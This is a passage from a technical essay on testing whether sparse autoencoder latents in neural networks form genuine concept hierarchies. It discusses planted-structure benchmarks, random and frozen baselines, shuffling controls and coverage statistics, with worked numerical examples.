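A shift with a clear component outside the child's vector would count against a purely higher-order parent, unless an omitted feature such as "nocturnal" caused it. A shift parallel to the child's vector would be weaker evidence in favour, because the direct bird contribution and the owl refinement may both grow in texts that are more about owls. If the bird contribution grows by (1, 0) and the owl refinement by (0, 0.5), the total shift is (1, 0.5), which a parent working through its child could also produce.

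The test's result also depends on the choice of child vector. An "owl" decoder vector that holds only the refinement, (0, 1), would make the test wrongly reject a higher-order parent, which shifts the activation along (1, 0.5). A concept vector measured against texts without birds is safer.

In a language model, the parent needs at least one layer of computation to affect the child, so an analyst would have to measure the parent at an early layer and the shift at a later one. But the early "bird" vector stays in the residual stream unless some layer cancels it, so the total shift would include its direct contribution even if everything the network computed from "bird" went through "owl". Comparing only what the intervening layers add would avoid this. Even then, text that mentions birds more often could strengthen both concepts without either affecting the other. To rule that out, researchers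 have to change the parent themselves while holding its children fixed.

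## Running the method on data with known structure

Nobody knows which hierarchies a real network contains, so results on real networks cannot show how often a method is wrong. An analyst has to learn that from artificial data with a known structure. The miss rate is the share of planted hierarchies that the method fails to report. The false-alarm rate is the share of data sets without a hierarchy in which it reports one anyway. If the artificial data resemble the network's activations, the two rates give the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule:

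P(S if H is true) / P(S if H is false) = (1 − miss rate) / false-alarm rate

If a method detects 60 per cent of hierarchies and wrongly reports one in 2 per cent of flat data sets, a positive result is 30 times as likely when the data have a hierarchy as when they are flat. A positive result therefore raises the probability of a hierarchy from 50 to 97 per cent.

The same rates apply to single arrows from parent to child, but false alarms are a bigger problem here because there are so many pairs to test. A dictionary of 10,000 latents has about 100 million ordered pairs. If 5,000 of them are true parent–child pairs and the method finds 80 per cent of these, the graph would contain 4,000 correct arrows. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would add about 10,000 false arrows, so about 71 per cent of the arrows in the graph would be false.

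### Planted trees

To test the Matryoshka SAE, Bussmann and colleagues built a tree of 20 features, each with its own direction in 20 dimensions. A child could be active only when its parent was, and each activation was the sum of the active features' directions. They trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, on these activations. In the ordinary SAE, absorption made the parent latents inactive whenever a child was active, so inferring parent-child links from coverage would have missed these pairs. The Matryoshka SAE kept its parent latents active and recovered the true feature directions with small errors.

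The design made the task easy. There were as many latents and dimensions as features, so there was no superposition. The Matryoshka SAE's sparsity control also targeted the true average number of active features, 1.23, which nobody knows for a real network.

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues reused this tree and varied the cosine between concepts with the same parent from 0 to 0.9. The tree has 11 top-level concepts, three of which have three children each. With perpendicular concepts, the Matryoshka SAE failed in two of the four runs shown. Costa and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps, while Bussmann and colleagues had trained for 40,000, which may explain some of the difference in results. Costa and colleagues' own MP-SAE recovered the whole structure at cosines of 0 and 0.3, and part of it at 0.6. At 0.9 it kept the levels separate but lost the similarity between siblings.

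Costa and colleagues attribute this last result to the MP-SAE's built-in bias toward hierarchy, and warn that this bias may work poorly on flat data. Their experiment did not test how often an MP-SAE would split flat data into levels, because every condition included the tree.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted a much larger structure of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 belong to 128 trees with three levels below the root and four children per parent, and the other 5,504 belong to no tree. Siblings are never active together, and a child's strength rises with its parent's. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the network has features.

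Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent by how closely its activations matched those of the nearest planted feature. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that occur when the feature is present) and recall (the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active). Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the activations contained information the SAEs missed.

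Errors of this size lower coverage. Suppose that parent and child latents each have a precision and recall of 0.88, that their errors are independent, and that the parent latent is active on about 10 per cent of the inputs where the child latent is active by mistake. Coverage is then 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.10, or about 0.79. A perfect planted pair would pass Wittenmayer and colleagues' threshold of 0.75 but fail Grandien and colleagues' threshold of 0.9, leaving aside their weighting by strength.

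The MP-SAE, which had done best on 20 concepts, reconstructed these activations better than any other design but recovered the planted features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, it reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features even less well. This problem could not have shown up on the 20-concept tree because each feature there had its own dimension.

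In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark and got a different ranking. They measured the average cosine between each true feature and the nearest latent. With 20 active latents, a TopK SAE (which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input) scored 0.64, and a Matryoshka SAE came last with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, and they used a different measure and a modified training procedure for Matryoshka SAEs, so both results can be right. But a miss rate from one paper is not safe to reuse for the same architecture with different settings.

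### Data without a tree

The planted-tree experiments mostly provide evidence about the miss rate, and that evidence is indirect because they score latents rather than the arrows between them. Researchers have studied the false-alarm rate much less.

| Study | Planted structure | Flat or merely correlated data | What the study scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | One tree of 20 features | None | Match between latents and features |
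| Costa and colleagues | One tree of 20 concepts | None; similarity of directions varied within the tree | Cosines within and between levels |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 128 trees with 10,880 features | 5,504 features outside the trees; correlations varied with the trees in place | Match between latents and features |
| Korznikov and colleagues | None | 3,200 independent features | Match between latents and features |

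Korznikov and colleagues used flat data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four kinds of SAE on it, each with 3,200 latents. When all features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three, including the Matryoshka SAE, explained roughly 70 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features, and one of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. When some features were far more common than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent.

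Korznikov and colleagues did not look for hierarchies in these SAEs, but the data would suit such a test well, since any arrow between latents would be a false positive. The test would be especially useful for a Matryoshka SAE, because its smallest group has to reconstruct every activation with few latents, which may make its early latents look general even when no general feature exists.

*SynthSAEBench* could also be used to measure a false-alarm rate. An analyst could match latents to features and count the arrows that join different trees or involve the 5,504 features outside them. Data with correlations but no hierarchy would be a harder test, because "owl" and "forest" may often be active together although neither is a kind of the other. The benchmark can generate correlated features by drawing a set of correlated random numbers for each input and activating each feature whose number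 exceeds a threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of these correlations but kept the trees. Removing the trees and raising the correlations would provide the missing control.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this artificial data to check whether common SAE scores rise with the SAE's true quality. The same check would work for coverage or the number of arrows in a graph.

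### Frozen dictionaries

Artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that nobody has thought of. TopK's large lead on the flat data, for example, disappeared when Korznikov and colleagues moved to a real language model. An alternative is to keep the real activations and prevent part of the SAE from learning. They did this in three ways:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting vectors throughout training.
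- A nearly frozen decoder may move, but each vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- A frozen encoder keeps random weights, so training adjusts only the threshold at which each latent becomes active and the decoder.

They trained these versions and an ordinary SAE on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. Each had 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active per token. The table gives averages over three training runs. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a review, where chance is 0.50. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

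| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In automated interpretability scoring, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict when the latent is active. The SAE with the nearly frozen decoder scored 0.88 on this test, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual scores are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores rather than a verdict against SAEs.

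The nearly frozen decoder, which produces the most striking matches on editing and interpretability, is not really random. A cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction still allows a vector to turn by 37 degrees. A vector that starts at s can become 0.8s + 0.6f, where f is a feature direction perpendicular to s, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. By comparison, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with the feature.

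The scores support this reading. When Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. A fully frozen decoder initialized the same way scored 0.56, so a little freedom to learn accounts for much of the performance. On probing, fully frozen decoders come close to trained ones, probably because some of the many latents will match a concept by chance.

Explained variance separates trained from frozen SAEs most reliably. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered three sets of activations, two kinds of SAE and five frozen versions of each. It was significantly better in 21 of the 30 on probing and 20 on editing. With three runs per version, though, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

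None of these scores measures a hierarchy, but the frozen SAEs would make good baselines for one. A frozen decoder is the natural control for claims about vectors, because it removes whatever the SAE learned about directions. An SAE with a frozen decoder still learns when each latent should be active, so a frozen encoder is a better control for claims about coverage. If the frozen encoder's random latents produced as many arrows and levels as trained ones, the graph would be weak evidence of which concepts the SAE had learned.

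### Untrained networks

Frozen SAEs still receive activations from a trained network. Heap and colleagues instead removed what the network had learned and trained a new SAE on each resulting version. One version was Pythia before any training. In another, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. As another control, they fed a trained network fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so no token had a consistent vector.

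For each SAE, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents and had a language model explain them. They then gave the model passages with marked tokens and had it use the explanation to predict whether the latent was active on those tokens. The random networks often scored as well as the trained one, while the noise control scored near chance. In small models, however, the random versions scored relatively low. They also cite an earlier study of one-layer language models in which such scores separated trained from random networks, and another in which SAEs found far more structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

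A random network can give interpretable latents because it passes on structure in its input. If x = Dz is a sparse sum of features and a layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths in z have not. Real layers are more complicated, but Heap and colleagues found a similar effect in small networks with nonlinear functions. On this view, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly, and the mistake is treating its latents as evidence of learning.

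According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other researchers who replied to the study seem to have accepted the result but attributed part of it to the scoring. The commenter adds that it is unsurprising if SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. This account is second-hand, but it fits the scoring method, because a latent that is active only on the token "owl" is easy to explain in any network.

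Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the networks. For each latent, they calculated how its total strength was spread over different tokens:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the first token's share of the latent's strength, p₂ is the second's, and so on. With base-2 logarithms, a latent active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks. It was generally lower in random networks and did not rise in this way, so their latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. But high entropy does not prove that a latent represents an abstract concept, because entropy was also consistently high in the noise control.

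This difference matters for hierarchies because a "bird" latent must be active on many tokens, such as "owl", "hawk" and "sparrow". With random embeddings, nothing in the network makes those tokens alike. An untrained network may therefore be an easy baseline for a hierarchy of meanings to beat, and beating it shows only that training matters. The version with trained embeddings is a harder test, since the embeddings may already place birds near each other. A hierarchy that still appears in that version does not depend on anything the later layers learned.

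### Parallel analysis

Psychologists have long used random data to decide how many factors to keep. A factor analyst usually begins with the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance that one component accounts for, on a scale where each standardized test has a variance of 1. If 20 tests were unrelated, every eigenvalue would be 1 in an infinite population, but in a sample some tests correlate by chance. With 200 people, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.65 on average, so the old rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1 keeps factors that are only noise.

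In 1965, the psychologist John Horn proposed a remedy called parallel analysis. The analyst generates many random data sets with the same number of people and tests, averages their eigenvalues at each rank, and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed these averages. If the real eigenvalues begin 5.0, 1.8 and 1.3, and the random averages begin 1.65, 1.5 and 1.4, the old rule keeps all three factors and parallel analysis keeps the first two. Many analysts now require a factor's eigenvalue to exceed the 95th percentile of the random values rather than their average. Some also shuffle each test's real scores among the people instead of generating new scores, which preserves the distribution of every test.

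Parallel analysis cannot show what caused a factor. Overlapping elements of the kind Thomson proposed would also produce a large first eigenvalue and pass the test. The test can miss weak factors too, because a large first factor leaves less variance for the others. In the example, the first factor accounts for 5 of the 20 units of variance, so the others average 0.79 each, compared with 0.97 in random data.

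Interpretability researchers cannot use the procedure unchanged, because they have so much data. With 100 million independent inputs and 2,048 dimensions, the largest random eigenvalue would be only about 1.01, so even very weak correlations would pass the test. A useful baseline for networks has to include sources of hierarchical patterns besides sampling error, such as differences in how common the latents are.

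### Shuffling the latents

Horn's idea carries over to a graph of latents as follows:

1. Fix the rules for drawing and pruning arrows. Build the graph and record the number of arrows and the depth, meaning the number of latents in the longest chain from parent to child.
2. Sort the inputs into perhaps ten bands by how common their token is in the text.
3. Within each band, shuffle each latent's strengths across the inputs, separately from every other latent.
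4. Rebuild the graph by the same rules, including the pruning, and record arrows and depth again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and compare the real graph with the shuffled ones.

If the real graph has 5,000 arrows and the shuffled graphs have 400 on average, chance accounts for up to about 8 per cent of the real arrows. If none of 999 shuffled graphs is as deep as the real one, the probability of a graph that deep under this kind of shuffling is about 1/1,000. An analyst can also use the shuffled graphs to choose the coverage threshold, for example the lowest one at which chance accounts for under 5 per cent of arrows. This would be less open to wishful thinking than picking the threshold whose families look most sensible.

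Arrows can appear by chance because many latents are rare. Suppose a child latent is active on 20 inputs and an unrelated latent is active on half of all inputs. There is a probability of about 0.0002 that the unrelated latent is active on at least 18 of the 20, which would give a coverage of at least 90 per cent. With 10,000 rare latents like the first and 50 common ones like the second, there are 500,000 pairs, so about 100 false arrows would appear.

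The bands matter when latents favour the same kind of token. Suppose rare tokens make up 10 per cent of the text. One latent is active on 60 per cent of them and another on 5 per cent, and neither is active elsewhere. If they are otherwise unrelated, coverage will be about 60 per cent. Shuffling across all inputs gives a baseline of 6 per cent, which makes the pair look closely related. Shuffling within bands gives the correct baseline of 60 per cent.

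Other kinds of shuffling answer other objections, and some explanations can be tested only by training a new SAE on altered activations.

| Control | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each latent across all inputs | How often and how strongly each latent is active | All relations between latents |
| Shuffle within token-frequency bands | The same, plus each latent's preference for common or rare tokens | Relations between latents within a band |
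| Shuffle within each document | Which latents occur in the same document, and so most effects of topic | Which latents are active on the same token |
| Swap activity between pairs of latents and inputs | How often each latent is active, and the number of active latents on each input | Which latents are active together |
| Train a new SAE on random activations with the same means and covariances | The SAE's training rules and the correlations between dimensions | Sparse features and any structure beyond the correlations |
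| Train a new SAE on an untrained network | The text, the network's architecture and the SAE's training rules | Everything the network learned |

The swap in the fourth row works on two latents and two inputs at a time. If "owl" is active only on the first input and "comma" only on the second, the analyst exchanges them, so that "comma" is active on the first and "owl" on the second, and repeats this many times across the data. This is the best shuffle for a TopK SAE, where latents compete because only a limited number can be active on each input. Shuffling each latent separately would break that limit.

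Shuffling a trained SAE's latents cannot show which structure came from the SAE's design. In a Tree SAE, for example, shuffling breaks the link that the gate enforces, so the real graph would score higher than the shuffled ones even if the network were random. The analyst therefore needs the last two controls for gated, Matryoshka and linked SAEs, and has to repeat the whole procedure on the altered activations.

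A shuffle that preserves every correlation between latents cannot test coverage, because how often two latents are each active and how correlated their activity is determine how often both are active, and therefore the coverage. An analyst must choose which correlations to treat as uninteresting, such as those due to topic or token frequency, and the test can rule out only those explanations.

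## Testing parent and child by when they are active

Coverage is the most common test of a parent and child because it requires only counting. Low and high values can be equally misleading. Absorption can lower coverage by making the parent inactive, and two unrelated latents can have a coverage of 100 per cent.

### Perfect coverage between unrelated latents

Cao and colleagues found examples in their Tree SAEs, which they trained on GPT-2 small with about 24,600 latents. One latent was active on 20 per cent of the test tokens, but the researchers could find no shared meaning in those tokens. Its decoder vector pointed roughly along the first principal component of the activations, the direction in which they vary most. Most latents with a clear meaning nevertheless had perfect coverage with it, so a search by coverage alone would make it the parent of nearly all of them.

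Another latent was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". By coverage, it had three children. Two represented narrower ideas about time, but the third was active on "Republican" and "Democrat". It counted as a child because the "time" latent was also weakly active on those words, and coverage counts any activation above zero. A Matryoshka SAE, which has no gate between parents and children, also had an unrelated parent-child pair with a coverage of 0.98.

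Taking the latents' strengths into account is an obvious remedy, and Cao and colleagues tested it by running four versions of the search, with and without strengths, and with and without scaling by each latent's maximum. The version that used only whether each latent was active, without scaling, found the most pairs that met their stricter definition of a hierarchy.

Sun and Stolfo (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many very active latents reflect something real, such as a token's position or part of speech, so discarding them all as noise could remove real features. When they removed the directions these latents span and trained new SAEs, fewer such latents formed. However, a latent can reflect a real feature and still be the wrong parent. For example, a latent for nouns would be active whenever an "owl" latent is, although an owl is not a kind of noun.

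### Correcting for how common the parent is

If a parent is active on a share q of all inputs, an unrelated child will have a coverage of about q. Coverage therefore has to be compared with q. Psychologists have a statistic for this, which Jane Loevinger proposed in the 1940s for tests whose questions run from easy to hard. An error is a person who passes a hard question but fails an easier one, and her coefficient H compares the number of errors with the number that unrelated answers would produce. For latents, an error is an input on which the child is active without the parent. If C is the coverage, then

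H = 1 − (1 − C)/(1 − q) = (C − q)/(1 − q)

H is 0 when coverage is at the level expected by chance and 1 when there are no errors. The table shows H for a coverage of 0.95. For a child active on only 20 inputs, the last column gives the probability that an unrelated parent would be active on at least 19 of them.

| Parent active on | Coverage divided by q | H | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
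| 90 per cent of inputs | 1.06 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 20 per cent | 4.75 | 0.94 | about 1 in a trillion |
| 2 per cent | 47.5 | 0.95 | below 1 in 10³⁰ |

With the most common parent, almost four in ten unrelated latents would reach a coverage of 0.95. With the rarest, practically none would.

This correction does not remove the meaningless parent that Cao and colleagues found. H is 1 whenever coverage is perfect, and a parent active on 20 per cent of tokens would not be active on all 1,000 of a child latent's activations by chance. Something must link the two, perhaps a type of token on which both tend to be active, but a high H does not show that they are related in meaning.

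Even so, the parent's frequency is a good guide to meaning. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on about 169,000 tokens from a spelling task. They defined each latent's parent as the least frequent latent that was active on at least 70 per cent of the child's tokens. A language model then wrote a short rule for each parent and child from examples. A pair passed if the parent's rule matched new tokens from the child and the child's rule did not match tokens on which only the parent was active.

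| Parent active on | Pairs tested | Passed | Passed with another parent of the same frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 per cent of tokens | 40 | 70 per cent | 0 |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 37 | 32 per cent | 0 |
| Over 10 per cent | 37 | 3 per cent | 0 |

Latents for Reuters and CNN, for example, had a latent for news media as their parent. Such cases were unusual, because 87 per cent of children had a parent active on over 10 per cent of tokens. If the tested pairs are typical, only about 7 to 12 per cent of all pairs would pass. However, the last column shows that coverage carries information beyond the parent's frequency.

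A parent can have high coverage because it is active on many unrelated tokens. In the same SAEs, Zhang and colleagues looked at latents for words beginning with a given letter, and at latents for parts of that group, such as words beginning with "st". In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, average coverage was 0.41 with 40 latents active per token, 0.91 with 160 and 0.99 with 640. The first increase came with a large drop in absorption. But at 640, coverage was nearly perfect largely because parents were active so often. The typical parent was active on at least half the tokens for about nine different letters, and only 16 per cent of the tokens that activated it began with the right one.

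A one-sided pattern can also arise without any hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points in a plane, none of which was a parent of another. For each cluster, they found the region where all the latents shared by its points were active. The regions for inner clusters covered 92 to 95 per cent of the neighbouring clusters further out, while the regions for those outer clusters covered 70 to 73 per cent of the inner ones. An analyst who saw only these percentages might mistake the clusters closer to the centre for parents.

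### The number of pairs

Rare children add a further problem because a search covers so many pairs. Suppose 100 possible parents are each active on 20 per cent of tokens, and an analyst pairs them with 24,000 latents that are each active five times in the sample. If all of them are unrelated, the probability that a given parent is active on all five of a child's tokens is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. There are 2.4 million pairs, so the search would find about

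100 × 24,000 × 0.00032 = 768

pairs with perfect coverage by chance. An analyst who then showed the ten most sensible-looking pairs would probably have a convincing figure.

Requiring more activations per child solves this quickly. With ten, the expected number of perfect pairs falls to about 0.25. But if the parents were active on 90 per cent of tokens, each child would need about 140 activations to bring the expected number below one.

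These figures assume that the five tokens are independent, but in text they often aren't. A rare latent may be active five times in one article about owls. In the worst case, all of a child's activations would fall in a single passage, and each parent would be active or inactive throughout it. The probability of perfect coverage would then be 0.2 rather than 0.00032, and the search would return 480,000 false pairs. Counting the documents in which a child is active is therefore safer than counting the tokens.

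### A condition on direction

The reconstruction condition, which Cao and colleagues add to coverage, takes the form of a score. If d(P) and d(C) are the decoder vectors of parent and child and d* is the direction of the child's concept, all of length one, the score is

S = min(d*·d(C), d*·d(P))

Because the score is the smaller product, a good match for the child cannot make up for a poor match for the parent. Suppose owls have the activation (1, 0.5), so d* is (0.89, 0.45). With a "bird" latent along (1, 0) and an "owl" latent along (0, 1), the products are 0.89 and 0.45, and the score is 0.45. An unrelated parent latent perpendicular to the owl activation would give a score of zero.

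The score cannot exceed 0.71 when parent and child are perpendicular, and they usually are nearly so. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Absorption can raise the score. An "owl" latent that has absorbed the bird content points along (0.89, 0.45), so the score rises to 0.89 even though the "bird" latent is inactive on owls. A high score therefore does not guarantee high coverage.

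Cao and colleagues train a probe, a simple linear classifier, to separate the tokens on which the child is active from all others, and use its weights as d*. They cannot use the child's encoder vector because training makes it nearly perpendicular to the parent's decoder vector, whether the parent is good or bad. If k is the small cosine between the two decoder vectors, the child's encoder vector is approximately d(C) − k d(P), so its dot product with d(P) is approximately k − k = 0.

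The probe's results were sensible in both case studies. For ten supposed children of the very active latent, thousands of other latents matched the probe's direction better than the parent did. The political child of the "time" latent also had a much lower score than its two siblings. But direction alone would have failed for one of those siblings, which was active on "Monday", because a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" ranked second for its probe and the "time" latent ranked third.

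Cao and colleagues overstate the case when they call the probe's direction the "true" one. The labels come from the child latent, so the probe can only recover whatever that latent responds to. Its direction also depends on what separates the child from other concepts, which may not be what the child shares with its parent. Suppose hawks have the activation (1, −0.5) and everything that is not a bird has (0, 0). The line that separates owls from both with the widest margin has weights along (0.45, 0.89). The bird direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with these weights, compared with 0.89 with the owl activation itself, so a real parent could get a low score if its other children are common.

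For the main comparison, Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary. A pair counted as hierarchical if both decoder vectors were among the five in the whole dictionary that best matched the probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than TopK, Matryoshka and MP-SAEs, and links from the built-in tree did slightly better than links found by coverage. Tree SAE training rewards this alignment, so ordinary TopK SAEs are a more informative test of coverage. Among the 20 latents in those SAEs with the highest coverage for each of 100 random parents, the ones with higher coverage met the condition more often, although nothing in the training linked coverage to the condition.

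### Seven scores for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues ran the fullest test of hierarchies by activity, turning their requirements into seven scores. They applied these scores to images, where they could use the similarity of two images as a substitute for similarity of meaning. In the table, sim(x, y) is the cosine between the image encoder's outputs for images x and y, and w is a latent's strength, rescaled from 0 to 1.

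| Score | Formula | Value at random |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence (which they call monosemanticity) | sum of w(x) w(y) sim(x, y) over pairs of images, divided by the sum of w(x) w(y) | Average similarity of two random images |
| Abstractness | 1 if the parent is less coherent than the child, otherwise 0 | 0.5 |
| Sibling similarity | average cosine between siblings' mean images, weighted by strength over the top 20 | Average for any two latents in the SAE |
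| Implication | P(parent active, given child active) | None given |
| Dominance | P(parent at least as strong as child, given both active) | 0.5 |
| Refinement | P(at least one child active, given parent active) | None given |
| Correlation | rank correlation between the parent's strength and its strongest child's, on images that activate any child | None given |

Implication is the same as coverage. The scores without a random value for comparison are hard to interpret, because the score expected by chance can depend on the shape of the graph. Refinement, for example, rises with the number of children. If every latent were active on 1 per cent of images and all were unrelated, a parent with 4.5 children would have a refinement score of about 0.04, and one with 58 children about 0.44. Those are the average numbers of children per parent in two of the study's SAEs.

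Sibling similarity is meaningful only when compared with the similarity of random pairs of latents in the same SAE. Random pairs had an average similarity of about 0.6 in most SAEs trained on CLIP but 0.85 in H-SAE, so a sibling score of 0.8 would be well above the random average in most of them but below it in H-SAE.

A more serious weakness of abstractness is that a meaningless parent would get the highest score as long as its children were coherent. An "animal" latent is less coherent than an "owl" latent because its images vary more, but a latent that is active on random images is also less coherent. The very active latent in GPT-2 small would probably score well on both implication and abstractness if these scores existed for text. Grandien and colleagues' pruning removes some meaningless parents by deleting latents with very many children.

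### Six SAEs on three encoders

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE, each with about 6,140 latents, 64 of them active per input. Five were a TopK SAE, an MP-SAE, an H-SAE and two Matryoshka SAEs, one with nested dictionaries and one with nested numbers of active latents. The sixth, EWG-SAE, divides its latents into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. The activations came from CLIP, from DINOv2 (an image network trained without captions) and from the part of Google's Gemma-4 E2B that handles image patches. For CLIP and DINOv2, they used 500,000 images to build the graph and another 500,000 to score it. The table gives the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

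| SAE | Latents in graph | Arrows | Children per parent | Latents at level three or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 13.4 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 15.8 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 17.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 4.5 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 16.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Most hierarchies had only two levels. The TopK SAE is not designed to be hierarchical, but a third of its latents appeared in the graph, and it scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries scored close to chance on coherence and abstractness, so its parents were no more general than its children by this measure.

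H-SAE did even worse. Its latents were about as coherent as random sets of images, and its abstractness was near zero, well below the 0.5 expected from random pairs. In almost every pair, the child was less coherent than the parent. For example, one parent was active on scenes of the environment and pollution, but the images for one of its children had no discernible theme. The tree therefore failed because the children were poor latents, not because the general and specific concepts were swapped.

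Only the Matryoshka SAE with nested activity had a deep graph. The difference in specificity was clear between its first and second levels but small below that. Around 1,700 of its latents also shared with a sibling more than half of the images on which either was active. These latents were mostly at the deeper levels, so some of the extra depth may consist of near-copies.

Grandien and colleagues also tested whether latents that are close in the graph have similar images, by adapting a correlation used to measure how well a clustering tree fits its data. The correlation was 0.25 for this SAE, the best of the five SAEs with a graph, and 0.02 for EWG-SAE, so even the best graph explained little of the similarity between latents.

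Some families include concepts that are not kinds of the parent concept. A "birds" latent had various birds below it, but also angels, presumably because they have wings. A "pool" latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, which share little besides the word. CLIP learned from captions, so this family may accurately describe how CLIP groups these concepts, but it is not a hierarchy of kinds.

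Another problem with the CLIP and DINOv2 results is that each activation describes a whole image. Wittenmayer and colleagues, who devised the graph method, used patches because they warn that whole images can link things like "field" and "cow" merely because they appear together. In their user study, people rated most pairs from the patch-based graph as mostly or fully related. A language model's choice of the more general latent matched the arrow 79.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They limited this check to pairs that were already coherent and related, so the figure for all arrows could be lower.

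The main trends were similar for all three encoders, although DINOv2 gave smaller graphs and the MP-SAE produced a single family on Gemma-4 in two of three runs. Grandien and colleagues infer that SAE training, rather than the encoder, causes most of the difficulties. The experiments are consistent with that, but they all used the same image collection and graph rule, and either could also produce similar trends.

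### Soft absorption

Even when a parent and child were active together, their strengths often did not fit a hierarchy. In the TopK SAE, parents were frequently weaker than their children, and the two strengths were poorly correlated. The average correlation was above zero for every SAE with a graph, but each also had many families in which the parent became weaker as its children became stronger, a pattern Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Matryoshka training and H-SAE's gate both reduced ordinary absorption but left much of the soft form, as the gate guarantees only that the parent is active.

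Soft absorption can result from the freedom in how parent and child divide their shared content. Suppose an activation is (1, 0.5s), where 1 is the animal content and s is how strongly the input is about birds. If the "bird" latent contributes (0.4s, 0.5s), the "animal" latent has to supply the remainder:

animal strength = 1 − 0.4s

The animal strength is 0.8 at s = 0.5, 0.6 at s = 1 and 0.2 at s = 2. It is zero from s = 2.5 upwards, which is ordinary absorption. The network's animal content was the same throughout, so the decline comes entirely from the SAE.

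But a low correlation doesn't establish that this has happened, because a parent's strength need not vary with its child's. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's generator of artificial data can represent either case. By default, it lets a child be active only when its parent is, but draws the child's strength independently. An optional setting multiplies the child's strength by the ratio of the parent's strength to the parent's average. They suggest that independence may be unrealistic for many natural concepts, which is plausible, but nobody knows how often it holds in a network. If the strengths are independent, even a perfect SAE would have a correlation of about zero.

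A negative correlation is stronger evidence, but normalisation could also produce one. Grandien and colleagues normalise the CLIP and DINOv2 activations before training. If this gives every activation the same length, a larger contribution from one direction leaves less for the others. For example, with two perpendicular latents and a length of 1, strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 can become 0.6 and 0.8, but they cannot both rise. Measuring the correlation between unrelated latents would show how much of the effect comes from normalisation.

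Dominance is the weaker of the two measures because a child can be stronger than its parent without any absorption. This happens, for example, if animal content has a length of 1 and whatever distinguishes owls has a length of 1.2. Grandien and colleagues give a similar example, in which a network may assign higher confidence to an image containing an egg than to the egg having come from a chicken.

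An absorbing latent may also not always be a child. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents did not begin with the relevant letter. One latent absorbed 306 tokens from the latent for "s", but only 56 per cent of the tokens it was active on began with "s". It was active on "stasis", but also on "estanding" and "isStatic". It apparently represented "st" anywhere in a word, which overlaps with "begins with s" but is not a special case of it. Zhang and colleagues also report that none of 7,067 absorbing latents lay under its parent in the graph, but this is weaker evidence because absorption itself lowers the coverage that would have placed a latent under its parent.

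### Scoring a graph by the rule that built it
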